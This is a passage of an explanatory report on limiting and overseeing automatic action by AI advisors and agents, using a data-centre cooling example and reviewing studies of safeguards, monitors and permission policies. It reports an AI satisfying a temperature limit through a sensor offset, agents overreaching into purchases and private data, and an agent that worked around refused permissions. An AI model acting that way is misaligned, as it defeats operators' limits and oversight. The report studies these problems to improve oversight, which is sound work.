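Some systems express uncertainty in words. *U-Lens* (2026), which concerns long answers from language models, cites studies in which such phrases affected people's trust, reliance and performance. Unlike a single percentage, words can also show which part of an answer is doubtful. An operator who reads "The load forecast is solid, but the outdoor sensor may be wrong" knows to check the sensor. But "fairly sure" may mean 65% to one operator and 90% to another. A tester can ask operators what percentage they attach to each phrase and use those percentages to calculate calibration.

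Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of options instead of one recommendation. It uses past cases to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For the cooling plant, the set of possible best setpoints for the night might be 8, 8.5 and 9 °C. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that a higher chosen rate tends to produce larger sets, and that a set guaranteed to be right would have to include every option, which would make it useless. Testers should therefore report the average size of the sets as well as how often they contain the right answer. The guarantee also holds only on average, over cases like those in the past, so it can fail in a heatwave for the same reason that a percentage can.

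*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that prediction sets are optimal for a cautious person who wants the best worst-case result, but that the best way to use them is otherwise not well defined. An operator who sees three setpoints might choose the coolest for safety, the middle one as a compromise, or the warmest to save energy. Before replacing percentages with sets, a supplier should show operators both versions of the same recommendations and compare how many good decisions they make with each.

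## Setting limits on automatic action

Even a well-calibrated AI advisor is sometimes wrong, and operators can't check every small change it makes. A plant that limits which changes the advisor can make without approval still has to decide how much checking those limits can replace.

Google's data centres moved from AI recommendations to limited automatic control in about two years. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that began in 2016 by recommending cooling settings, which operators vetted and applied themselves. The operators found this too much work, so the engineers let the AI change the settings directly, every five minutes. They kept it to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. The engineers reported that cooling efficiency was 12% better than before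 at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

### Size, rate and scope

A size limit restricts how far the AI can move a setting, like the cooling advisor's range of 6 to 8 °C. It stops gross errors, such as a setpoint of 17 °C or a Fahrenheit figure sent as Celsius. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let an AI run the chillers at a university and a mixed-use commercial building, and found that some sensors used different units from the limits. The plants used 9% and 13% less energy under the AI than under their rule-based controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

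The range allows any mistake that falls within it, including a setpoint of 8 °C on an afternoon that needs 7 °C. It also can't stop the advisor from failing to change the setpoint when a change is needed. Engineers should define the range by fixed temperatures. If the rule were "within 1 °C of the current setpoint", an operator who approved 9 °C would also be allowing the advisor to raise it to 10 °C without approval.

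A rate limit, here 1 °C an hour, stops sudden swings and gives people time to notice a change. Luo and colleagues similarly did not let chillers turn on and off more than once every two hours. A rate limit still allows slow drift, so the advisor could raise the setpoint from 6 to 8 °C in two hours without any single change looking unusual. If engineers count only the net change over an hour, the advisor could also move the setpoint up and down by half a degree every five minutes and stay within the limit. They can prevent this by counting total movement.

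A rate limit may also delay a correction. If a room starts to overheat while the setpoint is 8 °C, the advisor would need two hours to lower the setpoint to 6 °C. Engineers might therefore allow faster decreases than increases, if the chillers can handle them.

Scope limits specify which equipment the AI may control and in which conditions. The cooling advisor may change the setpoint, but not pump speeds or alarm thresholds, and the engineers might suspend that permission in a heatwave or when the outdoor sensor is offline. This stops a bad forecast from directly causing a bad pump command, but the advisor can still affect the pumps indirectly. If it raises the setpoint, the warmer water removes less heat, so the plant's ordinary controls may speed up the pumps to compensate, and the extra electricity can cancel the saving.

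For software agents, scope also covers the tools they can use. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that help run computer networks and IT services. It separates tools that read data, tools that propose changes and tools that carry them out. An agent with only the first two kinds can propose a bad change but can't apply it.

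### Reversibility and approval

Under a reversibility limit, the AI may act alone only if someone can undo the action before it does serious harm. The cooling advisor might be allowed to change a setpoint but not to switch off a chiller that can't restart for two hours. The limit doesn't prevent harm from a reversible mistake that nobody notices in time.

Undoing a command is also easier than undoing its effects. An operator can restore the setpoint to 7 °C in seconds, but the rooms may take an hour to cool, and a computer that has shut down from the heat may have lost work. Engineers should therefore measure how long recovery takes and set the limit so that the rooms recover before anything fails.

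Larger actions can go to a person for approval, as the 9 °C recommendation does. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, advises companies to limit AI control of physical equipment without a human in the loop. However, approval stops only the errors that the person recognises. In the earlier example, the operator approved 11 of 20 wrong recommendations, so approval alone would have stopped nine.

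Approval works better if the request states when the approval applies. Bilal and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer the proposed change, its preconditions, the checks already done, a plan for introducing it in stages, the triggers for reversing it, and links to the evidence. They caution that this information does not make the approval sound. For the cooling plant, a request might read: "9 °C from 22:00 to 06:00, if the hottest room is below 23 °C at the start. Hold 8.5 °C for the first hour. Return to 7 °C if any room reaches 24 °C." An operator's approval of this request at 20:00 would not cover running at 9 °C on a night that turns out much hotter than forecast.

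### A monitor that can override commands

Fixed limits on commands cannot guarantee results. Luo and colleagues' AI had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. It could always obey the action limits by discarding any action that broke them. To obey the sensor limits, it had to predict the readings, and the weather or a change in load could make the prediction wrong. A setpoint of 8 °C is always within the cooling advisor's range, but whether it keeps the rooms cool depends on the weather and the load.

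Run time assurance adds a separate monitor that compares each command with the state of the equipment and replaces or corrects any that would be unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore verify a simple monitor even if the controller is a neural network or a person.

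The controller in the opening example is a person, a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are allowed now from states that are safe, meaning that the system can stay within its limits from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it can't stop in time. Suppose the cooling plant's rooms must not exceed 25 °C. If a room is at 24 °C and warming by 2 °C an hour, and extra cooling takes 45 minutes to have any effect, the room will reach 25.5 °C whatever the monitor does.

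The simplest design switches to a backup controller, which here could be the plant's old rules with a setpoint of 7 °C. The switch can be abrupt, and control may flip back and forth when conditions are near the boundary. Engineers can prevent the flipping by keeping the backup active until a set condition is met or a person hands control back.

A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It measures the remaining safety margin, and the monitor lets that margin shrink only slowly as it gets small. For the cooling plant, the margin h is 25 °C minus the temperature of the hottest room, and the rule could be:

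rate of change of h ≥ −0.5 × h

Under this rule, a room 2 °C below the limit may warm by at most 1 °C an hour, a room 1 °C below it by at most 0.5 °C an hour, and a room at the limit may not warm at all. When a command would break the rule, the monitor makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies it.

Suppose, at the present load, the rooms stay at a constant temperature with a setpoint of 7 °C and warm by 0.5 °C an hour for each degree above that. The operator approves 9 °C, which warms the rooms by 1 °C an hour. The monitor allows this while the hottest room is at 23 °C or below. By the time that room reaches 24 °C, the monitor has lowered the setpoint to 8 °C, and at 25 °C it would lower the setpoint to 7 °C. In a real plant the water takes time to warm up, so the engineers would need a more complex rule that allows for the delay.

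This monitor stops commands that would overheat the rooms, whether they come from the advisor or the operator. It lets through commands that are merely wasteful, such as 6 °C on a mild night. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee lapses if the real plant differs much from the monitor's model of it. If the load rises so that the rooms need 6.5 °C to hold steady, but the model's figure is still 7 °C, the hottest room will settle at about 25.5 °C, half a degree too warm.

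A monitor can also fail because of bad sensor data, particularly if it shares sensors with the advisor. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a presentation on aircraft safety, Hook and Skoog include a separate component that checks whether the data are sound. They also prefer several simple monitors to one complex one, partly because simple monitors are easier to verify. The cooling plant could have one monitor for room temperature and another for how often the chillers start, with a rule for which takes priority if they conflict.

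A monitor can also intervene too readily, which may lead operators to disable it. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. If the plant's monitor intervened at 22 °C, it would block many good changes, and operators would soon want to turn it off.

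### When a check is worth making

Limits reduce the damage a mistake can do, which also reduces the benefit of looking for it. Suppose a recommendation is right with probability p, a wrong one costs L, and a check costs c and catches an error with probability d. The expected costs are:

without a check: (1 − p) × L

with a check: c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

The second is lower, so that checking pays, when:

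(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose the advisor is right 80% of the time, a thorough check catches 70% of errors, and the check costs £50 in time and delay. If a wrong change could cost £2,000, the check is worth 0.2 × 0.7 × £2,000 = £280, far more than it costs. If limits cap the loss at £200, the check is worth only £28, and the operator is better off skipping it.

An operator who stops investigating every half-degree change is therefore not necessarily relying too much on the advisor. More wrong changes will go unchallenged, so a raw count of accepted mistakes will make the operator's judgement look worse. A tester should work out which checks would have been worthwhile before counting skipped ones as failures. The 9 °C recommendation is outside the cap, so checking it is still worth £280, and the same operator can sensibly investigate it after ignoring a half-degree change.

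The answer also depends on the kind of check. Under the cap, a long investigation of each small change is no longer justified, but a quick look still can be. For example, if a glance at a gauge costs £10 and catches 40% of errors, it is worth £16 even with the cap in place.

Calibrated confidence can show which changes deserve more checking. With the £200 cap, a £50 check is worth its cost only when the advisor is less than about 64% likely to be right. Without the cap, that threshold rises to about 96%. An operator could therefore check a small change marked 60% and leave one marked 80% unchecked, provided that the percentages are accurate for that day's conditions.

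The formula leaves out the chance that a checker rejects a good change. If checkers reject one good change in ten, and each rejection loses £100 of savings, that adds 0.8 × 0.1 × £100 = £8 to the cost of checking.

### Small losses that add up

Ten mistakes of £200 each add up to the £2,000 loss that the limit was supposed to prevent. This is much more likely if the mistakes have a common cause. If ten changes each have a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one weather feed that is wrong 20% of the time, and an error in the feed makes every change wrong, the chance is one in five.

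The expected loss is £400 in both cases, but the best way to check differs. If the errors are independent, the operator would have to spend £500 on ten checks to save £280, whereas if they share a cause, one £50 check of the weather feed saves the same amount. Operators under a limit should therefore review runs of changes, perhaps once a shift, to see whether they tend in one direction or depend on the same reading.

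The range of 6 to 8 °C limits how far the temperature can drift, but not how much the cost can grow over time. An advisor that kept the setpoint at 6 °C through a mild month would waste a little electricity every hour without ever breaking a limit. If the company used the same advisor at ten plants, one bad update could cause the same small mistake at all of them.

A cumulative limit can stop such runs. Bilal and colleagues propose giving agents budgets and having them stop and call a person when a budget is used up. The plant could allow the advisor a total of 3 °C of movement a day, or require a review whenever its changes have used more electricity over the past week than the old rules would have. Such a budget needs measurements independent of the advisor, because the advisor's estimate of its savings may contain the same mistake as its recommendations.

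### Limits that are wrong or do not hold

How well the £200 cap works depends on the limits the engineers choose. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a rule but had great difficulty listing all the rules in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, which left the AI with no permitted action and returned control to the old rule-based controller. Others were too tight, and the team discovered several of these when the old controller took useful actions that the AI's limits had stopped it from taking. Comparing the two controllers' decisions is much less likely to reveal a missing limit, which may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

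A measured value can also stay within a limit when the actual value does not. In one case described by Luo and colleagues, the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so the AI learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. This satisfied the limit as the engineers had defined it, but if the chillers' sensors were right, the water was actually at 47 °F.

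In 2026, some limits that developers believed were in place for their AI agents did not hold. Even a modest chance that a limit will fail raises the value of a check. If the cap works nine times in ten when needed, and otherwise the full £2,000 is at risk, the average loss from a mistake is 0.9 × £200 + 0.1 × £2,000 = £380. A check is then worth about £53, slightly more than its £50 cost. In this example, an operator should go back to checking each change if the cap fails more than about 9% of the time.

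Engineers can test some of these limits by deliberately sending forbidden commands, in a simulator or at a quiet time, and confirming that the control software blocks them. The data centres Gamble and Gao describe checked each command twice, once against the AI's own list of constraints and again in the local control system. The second check is most useful if it doesn't share software or sensors with the first.

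There is little evidence that whole systems of limits work, at least for language-model agents in network and IT operations. Bilal and colleagues found that none of the 13 such systems they examined had been tested through the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and reversing it. A supplier who claims limits cap losses should show a test of the full sequence, including how long the reversal took.

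### Permitted is not the same as correct

The software checks a change only against the rules that engineers gave it, but operators may assume that someone has reviewed any change that passes the limits. Bilal and colleagues note that even a sound check does not guarantee a correct result if the evidence is stale, the equipment fails or the rules leave something out.

A blocked change may be a good one, as Luo and colleagues found with limits that were too tight. If operators treat every blocked change as an error by the advisor, they will underrate the advisor, and the engineers won't hear about limits that need to be relaxed.

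The display can lead operators to think that an allowed change is right or that a blocked one is dangerous. A green tick beside "8 °C" looks like an endorsement. "Within size and rate limits; forecast not checked" takes longer to read, but it shows the operator what still needs checking. For a blocked change, "Needs approval: above 8 °C" is better than "Unsafe", unless a monitor has predicted that the rooms will overheat.

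An operator who has sensibly let 200 half-degree changes pass without a check may also accept the 9 °C recommendation out of habit, even though checking it is still worth £280. Lack of practice can make checks less effective too. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. If the operator's chance of catching an error fell from 70% to 30%, the value of checking the large change would fall to £120. The check would still be worthwhile, but the operator would miss 70% of the errors.

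A plant can reduce this risk by making recommendations for large changes look different from routine notices and by asking operators to respond to them differently, such as by entering the reading from the hottest room. Operators also need regular practice judging recommendations for large changes, including some that are wrong, because routine changes no longer give them that practice.

### What operators must know about a limit

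The Auto GCAS rules are a useful model for what to tell people. The system must notify the pilot when an automatic recovery starts and ends, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for a recovery to work. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. At the cooling plant, the screen should likewise show how much of the hourly allowance the advisor has used, whether the monitor is working, and when it has altered a command.

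To check whether an operator understands the limits on automatic action, testers can show them a picture of the real screen and ask what will happen next. A signature on a training sheet isn't evidence that they understand.

| What the operator must know | Question | Correct answer in this plant |
|---|---|---|
| How the limits combine | The setpoint has risen from 6.4 to 7.2 °C in the past half hour. How high can the advisor take it in the next half hour? | 7.4 °C. The range extends to 8 °C, but only 0.2 °C of the hourly allowance is left. |
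| What happens at the limit | The advisor calculates that 8.5 °C would be best. What does it do? | It asks for approval. |
| What "within limits" covers | The advisor has moved to 8 °C and the screen shows "within limits". What has the software checked? | The size and rate of the change, but not whether 8 °C suits the load. |
| When protection is missing | The gauge in the hottest room fails. What will stop that room from overheating? | Possibly nothing automatic. The operator should find another reading or return to 7 °C. |
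| How to take over | You switch the advisor off while the setpoint is 8 °C. What happens? | The old rules return it gradually to 7 °C, and the advisor stays off until a person turns it back on. |

Testers should look at the answers one by one, because an average can hide a dangerous belief. An operator who thinks a limit is stricter than it is, or that the monitor works without the gauge, will skip needed checks, while one who doesn't know the monitor exists will mostly waste time. The test should also include a practical exercise in which operators confirm the advisor's readings using other instruments, as CISA recommends, and take back control from the advisor.

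Engineers should run each case on the control software before using the questions. If the setpoint goes to 7.6 °C when the answer sheet gives 7.4 °C, the answer sheet or the software needs correcting, rather than the operators.

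## What studies found when action was limited

Studies can show that people like an AI better when its actions are limited, that the limits reduce harm, or that people still catch the AI's mistakes when the limits are in place. These findings are easy to confuse, but none of them implies another. A supplier who claims that limits raise trust without raising overreliance therefore needs evidence that people still catch mistakes, as well as evidence about liking and harm.

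The ideal study would give two groups the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and limit automatic action for only one group. Research on aircraft and on AI agents covers parts of that comparison.

### Pilots and a system that acts at the last moment

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 up before it hits the ground, takes control only when a crash is imminent and returns it as soon as the danger has passed. One research project asked the people who tested and built the system why they trusted it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports on interviews with 15 experimental test pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) adds what the project learned about test pilots' culture and organisation. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational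 and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them.

The pilots cared most about needless pull-ups. To measure what pilots regard as needless, the designers had earlier asked pilots to fly towards terrain, begin a recovery at their own limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had acted earlier or later than they intended. The designers concluded from these flights that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

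A warning could not meet that standard. Niedober and colleagues explain that a pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery, so any warning that comes early enough to help will also annoy the pilot. An automatic recovery does not have to wait for the pilot to react.

This would be hard to copy in the cooling plant from the earlier example, where extra cooling takes 45 minutes to have any effect. A monitor there must act long before most operators would think it necessary, so some of its correct interventions will look needless and could cause operators to lose trust in it.

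The pilots also said they trusted Auto GCAS because it had proved reliable in tests. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes it was built for. Two arrows on the display move together as a recovery approaches, which helped pilots anticipate it, and they already knew the manoeuvre from training. According to Koltai and colleagues, some pilots trusted the system more before they had flown with it, because they thought highly of the people who developed it. An operator could trust a badly chosen limit for the same reason.

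The engineers were more cautious. They marked their position on a graph of trust against the system's capability, where the diagonal represented trust that matched capability. Their marks moved towards the diagonal as test results came in, but on average ended slightly below it. Niedober and colleagues connect this to a "healthy skepticism" in the profession. However, the engineers judged both their own trust and the system's capability, so the graph shows only whether they thought their trust was justified.

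The project did not measure complacency. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help them do so by showing how close they are to the ground. They have no flight records from before and after the system was introduced to test this. Koltai and colleagues report that Auto GCAS was promoted to decision makers and pilots as an improvement to combat as well as safety, partly because combat systems often had priority for funding. That message may have encouraged more aggressive flying.

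These studies provide good evidence that experts can come to like a narrowly limited automatic system, and good evidence about what helps them do so. They provide weak evidence about overreliance, because every test pilot had flown with Auto GCAS, there was no comparison group without it, and the system gives pilots no recommendations to accept or reject. Test pilots may also differ from the squadron pilots who were due to receive the system in 2014. Niedober and colleagues called for a field study of those squadron pilots, partly to look for misuse and disuse.

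### A safeguard in a flight simulator

A 2024 experiment at Georgia Tech compared an AI pilot that had a safeguard with one that did not. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues analysed results from 27 people, only one of whom was a licensed pilot. Each person sat in a simulated aircraft that an AI flew along a coast. They had to identify ships and keep the aircraft out of range of the armed ones.

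Each participant flew eight missions, one for each combination of four AI behaviours and two workloads. Easy missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and hard ones had 20 ships moving at 15 knots. The basic AI followed a search pattern and went wherever the person told it to, so the person had to steer it around danger. The collision-avoidance AI also took directions, but it used a control barrier function to change the route to avoid armed ships. This is the kind of rule that the cooling plant's monitor applies to its safety margin. A third AI could refuse the person's directions, and a fourth could propose a better search pattern for the person to accept or reject.

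*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, a second paper on the experiment (by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues), focuses on the basic AI and the version with a collision-avoidance safeguard. In easy missions the aircraft took negligible damage with either version. In hard missions damage rose with the basic AI, but the safeguard kept it low in most flights. The safeguard also made results more consistent. On a score from 0 to 1 that combined damage and time, the middle half of the hard missions spanned 0.163 with the basic AI and 0.057 with the safeguard. Missions took longer with the safeguard, but the results are still fairly direct evidence that a safeguard can reduce harm when people are busy.

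It is harder to tell whether people paid less attention with the safeguard. After each mission, they answered one question about what had happened. In the hard missions, 19 of 27 people (70.3%) answered correctly with the basic AI and 12 of 27 (44.4%) with the safeguard. But the questions were different. The paper's example for the basic AI is how many red targets appeared, and its example for the safeguard is which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second may be harder, and neither is about whether the aircraft was heading into danger. In the easy missions the two versions did not differ, and eye tracking showed no significant change in how much people looked at the control screen.

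The safeguard's failures are better evidence. When there were too many ships, the software sometimes could not find a route that satisfied all the barriers. It gave no warning, and the aircraft kept flying towards an armed ship. People who did not take over in time incurred damage, and five unusually high damage scores came from such failures. Agbeyibor and colleagues regard this as overreliance. The paper does not report how many people noticed a failure and steered away, so we cannot calculate how often they did so or compare that rate with how often people noticed similar dangers when flying with the basic AI.

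The evidence on trust comes mainly from interviews. Participants completed the trust questionnaire only once, after all eight missions, so there is no separate score for the safeguard. Interviewees said the safeguard gave them more trust in the AI, and those who had seen it fail said their trust fell. Most said that in real life they would hesitate to trust the AI close to enemy ships, which is where the safeguard was supposed to help. The second paper describes the drop in trust after a failure as better calibration, but trust can also drop too far, and the experiment had no measure to distinguish the two.

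The AI that refused directions without explaining why caused the most frustration. In hard missions, people answered the highest share of questions correctly when the AI asked them to review its proposed search patterns. That fits the idea that approving proposals keeps people involved, although the questions may again have differed in difficulty.

This experiment bears more directly on the supplier's claim than the interviews about Auto GCAS, because the same people worked with and without a safeguard. But the safeguarded version also planned detours and displayed them as a trail of green marks. The display might have led people to watch less closely, and the route planning might have reduced damage, regardless of what the barrier did. Participants also did not judge a fixed set of right and wrong recommendations.

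### Rules that users wrote for an AI agent

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent tried to take 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying an airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

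One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, and people decided only on the ten it referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. These rules resemble the scope limits at the cooling plant.

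The people who wrote rules let through the most overreach.

| Overreach actions | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Shown to a person | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved when shown | 96 (40%) | 142 (46%) | 133 (67%) |
| Carried out under an "allow" rule | – | – | 15 |
| Blocked by a "never" rule | – | – | 31 |
| Carried out in total | 96 (40%) | 142 (46%) | 148 (60%) |

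After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the group with rules blocked less overreach than the group that decided whether to approve each action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

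The rules stopped little because people mostly used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". None of the tasks required private information, but people could not have known that. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. Some had said in a questionnaire beforehand that an agent should never take a particular action, yet when the agent asked to take such actions under their "ask" rules, they approved 24 of 56.

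People with rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the 67% approval rate is not a fair comparison on its own. Someone relaxed about spending might choose "ask" where a stricter person would choose "never". The totals avoid this problem because they include everything the rules blocked. Overreach still went ahead 60% of the time with rules and 40% without them.

Another possible flaw is that Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after random assignment. But among the 94 people from the original random sample, the gap between the group with rules and the group that approved every action was 25 points (interval 9.8 to 40.2), although only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

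Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they pile up, does not explain the result well. People with rules received 10.9 requests on average, and people who reviewed every action received 18, yet the people with more requests refused more of the overreach. Fatigue also had little time to build up in a session of about 11 minutes. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask them for reasons, and the groups did not differ reliably in how much control they felt they had.

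Some of the overreach was welcome. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. When people decided on every action, 88% approved the call, as did everyone whose rules led the agent to ask about it. Without that action, the approval rates would be 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern does not depend on it.

Yan's experiment is the most relevant of these studies to whether people catch mistakes under limits, because all three groups faced the same unwanted actions and the experiment measured how many went ahead. The results give suppliers reason to worry. People with rules felt about as much in control as people without them but were less protected, a problem that a satisfaction survey would not have revealed.

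The experiment still does not show that limits caused the extra approvals. People with rules also went through an extra set-up step, saw some actions run without their involvement and received fewer requests. Yan therefore compares whole designs and does not attribute the difference to any one feature. No real money or private data was at risk, and at the cooling plant the engineers would set the limits, not the operators. Judging whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions is also a different task from judging whether 9 °C is too warm.

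### What experienced users say about permissions

Professional programmers approve agents' requests every day, with real files at risk. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

When asked what made them more likely to grant a permission, 81.3% of the respondents chose access with a clearly bounded scope and 82.2% chose a controlled or isolated environment. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

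Limits may also reduce attention. Three of the 18 interviewees said that they watched less closely when an agent worked in a controlled environment. One survey respondent wanted agents confined to chosen folders and tools so that constant attention would not be necessary. Watching less closely is reasonable if the agent cannot do much damage within its limits, but riskier if the limits are wider than the person remembers. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee did not want.

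A refusal may also prevent less than the person expects. Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method stayed within the limits. At the cooling plant, an advisor that cannot get approval for 9 °C might make several smaller changes, each within its limits, that together use up much of the same safety margin.

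A third of respondents (33.6%) also said that they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said that they oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. About one in five said that they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said that they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If operators behave the same way, they might still check a jump to 9 °C after they have stopped looking at half-degree changes. These figures are self-reported, and the study included no observation of actual approvals.

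Salerno and colleagues also cite the 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They take this as a sign of fatigue, but the rate alone can't show that. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 50 of them are bad. A careful reviewer who refused all 50, and 20 good ones by mistake, would approve 93%. A careless reviewer who refused 70 at random would also approve 93%, but would let through about 46 of the 50 bad requests. To tell these reviewers apart, the developer would have to know which requests were bad. A single average also doesn't show how approval changes as people gain experience.

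A tester should be just as careful with high approval rates at the plant. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline, and that developers should not treat them as a standing preference. Operators could approve every request to go to 8.5 °C without checking the requests.

### When people want the agent to ask first

A small experiment suggests that people want limits mainly on certain kinds of action. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

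Students' trust in the agent averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 when it compared internships, planned a schedule, checked whether an assignment was ready to submit or looked up a payment deadline. It averaged 3.10 when the agent emailed a professor without showing them the message first. Their wish to be asked before the agent acted was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students named the missing preview or confirmation as a concern. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

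Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that people regret what an agent did for them even when it did it well. They think trust was low because the email could not be unsent and someone else would read it. They contrast the email with the assignment check, where a mistake would have harmed the student more, yet trust stayed high. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and did not submit it. The students could check its answer before acting on it, so the task was closer to a recommendation than to an automatic action.

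The students also rated the agent's success lowest on the email task, with an average of 3.70, compared with 4.30 or more for the others. Some of the lost trust could therefore reflect a poorer email. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways and that they cannot separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility to others.

These results make it plausible that operators at the cooling plant would be more comfortable with automatic setpoint changes, which they can reverse, than with an advisor that shuts down a chiller. The results do not show that limiting automatic action would raise trust, because every student used the agent with the same permissions. The study also did not count how many mistakes the students caught. A confirmation step might have made them feel better about the email without helping them spot an error in it.

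### No comparison changes only the limit

None of these studies varied the limit alone while giving everyone the same recommendations.

| Study | Did people like or trust the limits? | Did the limits reduce harm? | Did people still catch mistakes? | Bearing on the supplier's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS interviews: Lyons and colleagues, Koltai and colleagues, Niedober and colleagues | Yes, among test pilots and engineers | Flight tests suggested so, but the interviews did not measure it | Not measured | Weak: nobody worked without the system for comparison |
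| Simulator: Agbeyibor and colleagues | Yes, in interviews, until the safeguard failed | Yes, in hard missions | Some people missed failures, but the rate is unknown | Moderate: route planning and the display changed too |
| Agent permissions: Yan | No reliable difference in felt control | No, more overreach went ahead | Less often than people who approved every action | Moderate, and the closest on mistakes: whole designs differed |
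| Practitioners: Salerno and colleagues | Yes, by their own account | Not measured | Not measured, though some said they paid less attention | Weak: self-reports only |
| Students: Pochampally and colleagues | They wanted a limit on sending email | Not measured | Not measured | Weak: no limit was tested |

The answers in the first column are mostly favourable, and a supplier could truthfully quote them. The column on mistakes contains the least evidence, and that evidence is unfavourable. It does not prove the supplier wrong, because both experiments changed other things along with the limit and neither took place in a control room. Still, evidence of liking or of reduced harm cannot replace a count of accepted mistakes.

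The two experiments may also have found different effects on harm because their limits worked differently. The barrier in the simulator acted whether or not the person agreed, while most of the rules in Yan's experiment did nothing until a person made a decision. A monitor that overrides dangerous commands could therefore protect a plant much better than a rule that sends large changes to a tired operator.

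### Whether limits count as more automation or less

A 2014 meta-analysis of research on automation in general, by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, found that more automation tends to improve routine performance but leaves people worse at recovering when the automation fails. An experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), which Agbeyibor and colleagues cite, found that problems increased from manual work to partial automation to full automation. The simulator results fit this pattern, since the safeguard helped until it failed and some people then did not take over.

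It is unclear how these findings apply to limited action, because a limit can mean more automation or less. Suppose the cooling advisor is allowed to move the setpoint between 6 and 8 °C. If it previously only made recommendations, we would expect from the meta-analysis that routine control would improve but reactions would be slower when the advisor goes wrong. If it previously controlled the setpoint freely, the limit returns some decisions to the operator, so recovery might improve. A supplier who reports that limits helped should say how much the advisor controlled before they were introduced.

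Limits on rate and size also make mistakes easier to recover from, so a loss of skill or attention that would be dangerous with an unrestricted advisor might do little harm with a limited one. This argument applies only inside the limits. The operator still decides on recommendations outside them, such as one of 9 °C, and we cannot tell from general findings about automation whether automatic changes within the limits make those decisions worse.

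### Whether a safeguard encourages risk

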